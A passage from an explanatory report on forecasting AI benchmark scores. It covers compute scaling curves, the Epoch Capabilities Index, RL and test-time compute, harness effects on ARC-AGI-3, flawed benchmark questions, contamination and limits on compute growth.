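| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves shifted over time by dividing models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting each curve to one period and checking it against the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more than the intended 2% of later models scored above the earlier curve.

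In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The 54% in the table comes from a fit to all periods together, so it probably understates what the newest recipes can reach in mathematics with 10²⁴ FLOP.

The stability of the other four curves is weaker evidence than it seems. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they tested whether a curve remains stable over time, not whether it extends to larger models. Among leading models, many of them closed, attainable scores on the hardest GPQA questions rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition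 showed no such pattern.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method behind it. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program fits these values to all the known scores together, in this case 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

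Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 5, with difficulties of 2 and 3. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score 12% on the first and 0.1% on the second. GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 96% and 15%. The easier test separates GPT-4 from weaker models and the harder one separates GPT-5 from stronger ones, so together they cover a wider range of capability than either alone.

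The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its α to 1. The published index uses the same method with different units and newer data.

On the original scale, the best available model improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used neither dates nor compute, so the steady rise is not built into the method. But when Ho and colleagues allowed the trend's slope to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because of reasoning models.

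The bend is less certain than these figures suggest. In tests on artificial data with no acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and the change measured in the actual data was just below the twofold threshold used in those tests. METR found that growth in the length of tasks that models can complete sped up by a similar factor in 2024, which makes a real acceleration more likely. Neither result shows how much of any acceleration came from compute.

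### From the index to a single task

Even an accurate forecast of the index leaves the score on a particular benchmark uncertain, because predicting that score also requires the benchmark's α and D. These are hard to estimate for a new test on which almost every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

For example, GPT-5 would score 15% on both a benchmark with α = 5 and D = 3 and one with α = 3 and D = 3.23. GPT-4.5 would score 1% on the first and 3% on the second, a difference that could easily go undetected with only a hundred questions. A model 0.55 units above GPT-5, about a year's progress, would score 73% on the first and 48% on the second.

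Models with the same index value can also have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability value implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Burnham, at Epoch AI, analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he named "Claudiness", that separates models strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics from the rest.

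The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any questions or answers. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a developer whose models improved mainly in those areas could move up the index without getting better at the task a forecaster cares about.

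## Compute spent after pretraining

Until late 2024, nearly all training compute went to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had taken about 100 times as much compute to pretrain as to post-train. A forecaster could therefore plot scores against pretraining compute and lose little accuracy. Since then, developers have also raised scores by post-training models for much longer and by letting them reason at length before they answer, so two models with equal pretraining compute can now score very differently.

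### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Each whole-numbered GPT up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI spent its compute. The new post-training methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute by about a factor of ten without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. The factor of ten varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate from limited data.

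The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted a curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, then extended it to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

The same kind of curve would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scores slightly less than 0.6 units above GPT-4.5. At the Llama slope of 0.39 units per OOM, a gap that size takes about 1.5 OOMs, or 30 times the compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve implies about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, more than ten times the figure for Grok 4. Continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models gives about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which is still far too high.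 Post-training may not explain the whole discrepancy, since OpenAI presumably also improved its data and pretraining methods.

The best models were often not the largest, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold every year.

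A model's total compute is hard to define. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's. It is also unclear whether to count experiments. If we count all the trial runs before the final one, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

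Most of the growth in post-training has been in reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) studying how scores rise during RL. They fitted

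score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is RL compute, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. Against the logarithm of compute, this is an ordinary sigmoid with an adjustable ceiling.

The study's longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%. Without the earliest points, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

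That forecast is good, but it covers only a doubling of compute (0.3 OOMs), and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A benchmark can behave differently. Some of the study's runs with small batches soon stopped improving on outside tests while still improving on problems from the training collection.

Longer forecasts depend mainly on the ceiling, A. In one comparison, B was about 2 for Khatri and colleagues' recommended recipe. At that value, the score rises from a tenth to nine tenths of its total gain as compute grows ninefold, so most of the improvement happens within one OOM. Five OOMs later, the forecast is essentially A. But A changes with the recipe. In one experiment, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although those runs were behind at first. A much larger model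 overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of its RL compute. A long-range forecast would therefore require the ceiling for a recipe and a base model that don't exist yet.

A forecaster with only short runs may be unable to estimate the ceiling. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, which approximates the middle of the sigmoid. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code, and fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained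 on mathematics and code began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the straight line overshot by a growing margin.

Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks held up well over that distance, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Gains from RL don't carry over evenly to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the results of RL in its experiments depended on how the base model and the training problems fit together, as well as on total compute.

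### How pretraining and RL combine

Because the gain from RL depends on the base model, a forecaster can't simply add an RL curve to a pretraining curve. Shen and colleagues measured the interaction in chess, where it was practical to vary both. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

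The pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL, with a slope that rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their training tokens. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also led to higher scores and faster gains under RL.

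This suggests that forecasters could repair the two-step projection by predicting loss from pretraining compute as before, then predicting the score from both loss and RL compute. But the largest pretraining budget in the main chess experiments was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost seven OOMs below Grok 4, and chess puzzles have a single best move that a program can check. Nobody has shown that such a law holds for a frontier model on a mixed set of benchmarks.

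### Longer reasoning at test time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the developer or user can let it write more. The compute this takes is called test-time or inference compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares its effect with that of compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL), relying mostly on charts OpenAI published. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. In both cases the score rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more at test time.

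A later OpenAI chart showed a similar slope. Over four OOMs of RL compute, from early in o1's training to the end of its successor o3's, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%. Scores rose over only one OOM in the runs of Khatri and colleagues, possibly because OpenAI's chart combines two models and their recipes.

More test-time compute doesn't always improve accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three small reasoning models on mathematics problems, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning so that it would continue. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Dividing the same number of tokens among separate attempts and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by up to 20%. Predicting a score therefore requires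 knowing how a model uses its tokens as well as how many it uses.

Forcing a small model to continue is artificial, and larger models that choose when to stop may avoid much of this decline. The decline also depends on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that with longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks but fell on tasks built to expose failures. The contest tasks on which larger models had done worse showed little decline with longer reasoning, so the two kinds of inverse scaling seem to have different causes. Longer reasoning can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that on questions that depend on factual knowledge, the benefit flattens and can turn negative.

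### What the gains cost

Ord argues that these gains are expensive in a way that pretraining gains were not, because a developer pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model but pays for training only once. On Ord's reading, most of the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 came from writing about 30 times as many tokens, and only a small part from better answers at the same length.

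RL seemed to raise scores with little extra compute because it started from almost none. Suppose that RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining and that the score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute, as on OpenAI's charts. Raising RL compute a hundredfold adds 30 points and only doubles total training compute. Another hundredfold increase adds another 30 points at best, but multiplies the total by about 50. The score therefore rises about 100 points per tenfold increase in total training compute in the first step, and about 18 in the second. Extrapolating from the first step would overestimate the second slope by a factor of more than five, even though the effect of RL had not changed.

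Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, and concludes that inexpensive growth in RL compute was almost over by November 2025. The millionfold estimate relies on a series of rough conversions, including one from older work that equates 100 times more training compute with 1,000 times more inference compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argues that the resulting cost falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell by about a factor of three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly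 estimates that the price of a given score generally falls by a factor of five to ten a year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that mostly lacked numbers on the compute axis, and the methods have probably improved since o1. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the recommended recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did.

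The two positions are largely compatible, because a new capability can be very expensive when it first appears and cheap two years later. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore has to specify a spending limit and the date to which that limit applies.

### One model, two scores on the same day

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs a model during a test and controls its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. The effect can be very large when a task takes many steps. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

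In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

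When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on non-public games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long records. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost |
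|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on the same day and with the same pretraining and post-training. At low effort, the two harnesses' scores differed by 80 points. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

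The effort setting is also a poor measure of test-time compute here. With the Standard harness, the maximum setting cost the least and scored the highest, and low effort did worse than none. If cost is a fair guide to the compute used, a plot of score against test-time compute would slope downward. One likely reason is that models make fewer moves when they understand a game sooner.

Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. TNW's later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra was 55 points ahead of Sol on that harness, and the other 37 points came from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter. A trend line through 7.8% and 99.9% would count all 92 points as progress between models.

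ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. A forecaster can reasonably use either harness, but must use the same one for the past scores and the prediction.

### Missing compute figures

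Developers rarely publish the numbers outsiders would need to separate these effects. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its original o1 chart, and Ord notes that companies often treat the training curves of leading models as confidential. The few known figures differ widely. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining.

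Forecasters have even less information about the compute used for closed models of 2026. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had grown so large that expanding it further would take a lot of compute. A year later, Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's list of known training runs, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either Epoch AI had no estimate for GPT-6 Astra, or its estimate was lower than Grok 4's. Either way, a forecaster cannot confidently place Astra's scores on a compute axis, let alone divide its compute between pretraining and RL.

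### What a forecast has to specify

An early-2026 forecast that a model would pass 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by October would have been right or wrong on the day of Astra's release depending on the harness. A forecast must therefore specify the harness, including the tools, memory and number of attempts it allows. It must also give pretraining and post-training compute separately, in the same unit. RL studies often report GPU-hours, which can't be converted to FLOP without knowing the processor and its utilization. If a larger model supplied training data, the forecast should specify whether that model's compute counts. It also needs a limit on test-time compute per task, preferably in FLOP or tokens, because a label such as "high effort" can mean different things for different models.

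A complete forecast might state that a model with 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL will score between 60% and 75% on a named benchmark, with one attempt per question, at most 50,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. If the developer publishes only the score, outsiders can check the score forecast but not whether the model was trained with the specified amounts of compute.

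## Ceilings, faulty questions and test-specific training

A forecast that specifies the harness, the compute and the token limit can still be wrong because of the benchmark's questions. Some questions have wrong answers in the key, and others have appeared in the training text. Benchmark makers also correct or replace questions, sometimes after a forecaster has fitted a curve but before the forecast's target date.

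### The highest possible score

If the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that always answers correctly scores 90%, which is the benchmark's ceiling. An S-curve that rises to 100% is only slightly wrong while scores are low, but the error grows as models approach the ceiling. Forecasts are often about scores near the ceiling, because people want to know when models will solve a benchmark.

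Forecasters can correct for this by rescaling the scores so that chance becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1, as Finnveden did. Suppose two models, one OOM of compute apart, score 60% and 75% on a benchmark with four options per question. The table shows S-curves through these scores under three assumptions about the range, where k is the steepness per OOM.

| Assumed range of scores | Rescaled scores | k | One OOM further | Three OOMs further |
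|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 60%, 75% | 0.69 | 86% | 96% |
| 25% to 100% | 47%, 67% | 0.83 | 87% | 97% |
| 25% to 90% | 54%, 77% | 1.05 | 84% | 89% |

Correcting for both chance and the ceiling makes the curve about 50% steeper but lowers the forecast. The forecasts differ by at most 3 points one order of magnitude of compute ahead. After 1.6 orders of magnitude, however, the curve without the ceiling correction passes 90%, which an accurate model cannot do with any amount of compute if the ceiling is 90%.

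The ceiling is often a guess. For translation, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* assumes a ceiling of 55% on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A model that scores 40% is 73% of the way to that ceiling, but it would be 89% of the way if the true ceiling were 45%.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the ceiling as part of the fit, which works only if some models already score close to it. They found that scores on some tasks soon level off at a limit that depends on model size. A plateau can therefore reflect model size rather than faults in the remaining questions, so someone has to check those questions to find out.

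### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from public Python projects. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

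The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks and the rest were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. A model scoring 80.9% would then have solved 97% of the sound tasks, and the slowdown would show little about the models.

But some models do pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If a model with a score of 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, it would have solved only 89% of the sound ones.

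OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by humans found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

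The broken tasks did not all lower the scores. For 9.4% of the tasks in the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Another 25% or so had other faults, most of which can make correct work fail. A model that failed all of those tasks would score at most 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. So we can't calculate a ceiling by subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100%.

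Neither audit came with corrected scores for earlier models, so a forecaster cannot refit the old curves to corrected data. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports results from its own tests. It also made major changes to its harness for the benchmark in February 2026, which is another reason to check that earlier and later scores are comparable before joining them.

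### Questions that models have seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. To test for it, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID. The experiment shows that some of the material was in the models' training data, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

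Contamination can also change the slope of a curve. Suppose three models of increasing size can each solve half of new problems, but have memorized the answers to 0%, 10% and 20% of the test. They would score 50%, 55% and 60%. A forecaster would see steady progress with scale, although all three models have the same ability to solve new problems.

Developers try to remove overlap between training data and test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check covers only the tasks added at that stage of training, so it would miss test questions in the web data used earlier to train the underlying model.

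New questions are a better safeguard. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have read about older vulnerabilities, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes a new version of the benchmark built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. But a forecaster can't add scores on new questions to an old curve without also testing the older models on those questions.

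Contamination affects some benchmarks more than others. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that it had raised leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

### Practice for the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on many questions of the same kind, even if none of them are test questions. In *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that this practice distorts comparisons between models and claims of emergence. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that scores can be inflated over time.

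For example, suppose an older and a newer model were trained with the same compute and score 45% and 60% on a benchmark. If a researcher gave both the same further training on similar questions and their scores rose to 62% and 64%, most of the 15-point gap would have come from the newer model's better preparation for the test. Anyone who fitted a curve to the uncorrected scores would attribute all 15 points to a better training recipe, or to compute if the newer model had used more of it.

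How much post-training matters depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have had no post-training, with the best scores that post-trained models reached at the same pretraining compute. The base models came close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fell far below them on difficult mathematics and instruction following.

The same problem affects apparent emergence. If a jump in scores reflects learning the question format, as in the Qwen experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the jump should appear in smaller models once every model gets the same practice. If it still appears at the same model size, that is better evidence of a new ability.

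Developers have a reason to train models specifically for popular benchmarks. For example, SWE-bench Verified scores had become standard in announcements of new models. A curve fitted before a benchmark became popular may therefore underestimate later scores, even if it describes the effect of compute correctly.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark makers often discard questions that current models can answer. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* noted in 2020 that this was already common. ANLI's makers did this in three rounds. In each round, they trained a new model on the earlier questions and then asked people to write questions that fooled it.

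Building a benchmark from questions that a model failed can make later progress look larger than it is. Suppose a benchmark maker tests a model on 1,000 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones. The model fails about 50 easy questions and 450 hard ones, and the maker keeps only those. The model's score on the new benchmark is therefore zero, but it would score about 18% if it took the test again, because it would solve most of the easy questions and a few of the hard ones. A line from zero to the next model's score would count those 18 points as improvement.

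Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of faulty ones. If 3% of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key and a model solves 80% of the others, it will fail 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. A benchmark made from those 224 questions would be 13% faulty, so its ceiling would be 87% instead of 97%. OpenAI found the same pattern when it audited the tasks o3 had failed.

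In the most extreme case, a benchmark starts with only questions that no model has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures from 652 that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Almost all earlier models would score zero, which leaves little data for fitting a curve.

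### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's Tier 4, its hardest section, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in about 14 months, and its questions changed during that time. It began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. o4-mini had the best early score, 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*).

Epoch AI underestimated the errors in FrontierMath for a long time. It first estimated that 7% of problems had errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) allowed for a 10% error rate when estimating how many problems models could solve in the three easier tiers, given any number of attempts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The corrected version, released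 on 12 June and described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

Scores rose across the board on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but rankings hardly changed, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For example, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the original Tier 4, and a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists 58.5% on the corrected one.

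| Model | Tier 4 questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Corrected | 58.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% |

A simple ceiling correction would have predicted most of GPT-5.4 Pro's gain. If correct solutions to all 19 faulty problems were marked wrong, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. Dividing the model's original score of 38% by that ceiling gives 61%, close to its 58.5% on the corrected set. On the three easier tiers, the same calculation raises its score from 50% to 87%, compared with a listed score of 82.5% on the corrected version.

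The score rose by 92 points from o4-mini to Astra. About 32 of these points came from better results on the original questions, 40 from better results on the corrected ones, and 20 from the change in questions. This division is rough because one problem is worth about 2 points and the two GPT-5.4 Pro scores may come from runs with different settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, so some of the gain on the original questions may come from longer reasoning.

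OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. This access does not seem to explain its models' high scores. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI could not see, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026. Astra passed 90% in September. The original questions had a ceiling near 62%, which made a score of 90% practically impossible, but the market's rules allowed a corrected question set of comparable difficulty to count. Anyone forecasting before the correction therefore had to predict the correction as well as the models' progress.

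## Weighing the extrapolation against other evidence

A compute projection gives a score for a model of a certain size, but most people who use forecasts want to know what models will score by a certain date, so the forecaster has to convert compute into time. Other methods forecast scores by date without using compute, and some have done better in back-tests.

### From compute to dates

Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at about 5 times a year, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. If compute grows by a factor g each year, an increase of n orders of magnitude takes

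years = n / log₁₀(g)

If compute grows 5-fold a year (g = 5), it takes 4.3 years to grow by three orders of magnitude. It would take 3.9 years at 6-fold growth and 5.0 years at 4-fold growth.

The starting date matters about as much as the growth rate. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and still had the largest known training run in September 2026. A run a thousand times larger would arrive in late 2029 if we count from Grok 4's release, or around the end of 2030 if we count from September 2026. The later date is right if no developer used more compute during those 14 months, and the earlier one may be right if some developer did so without disclosing it.

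Both dates assume that training compute keeps growing at the same rate, but part of that growth comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier runs get 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by about 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

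Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Over 4.3 years, sales would grow about 50-fold while the compute used in the largest training run grew a thousandfold. Training compute could grow faster than chip sales only if the largest run used a larger share of the chips, lasted longer or used the chips more efficiently.

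| Assumption | Growth per year | Years for three OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 5× | 4.3 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 5.4 |
| Growth matches chip sales | 2.5× | 7.5 |

Money could also run short. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a $300 million run would become a $65 billion run after 4.3 years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, and that spending is growing fourfold each year. A $65 billion run is therefore conceivable, though it would need a developer with much higher revenue than developers have today.

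Power is another constraint. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that, if the trend continues, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. A forecaster can therefore check a projection for the next two years against sites already under construction, but not a projection for 2030.

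Very large runs also have to move large amounts of data between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this begins to limit scaling at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude above Grok 4, and that unavoidable delays impose a harder limit at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Processing more examples at once might overcome both limits. In 2024, Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and delays together and concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

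Feasible growth may still not happen. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the trends will continue but lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

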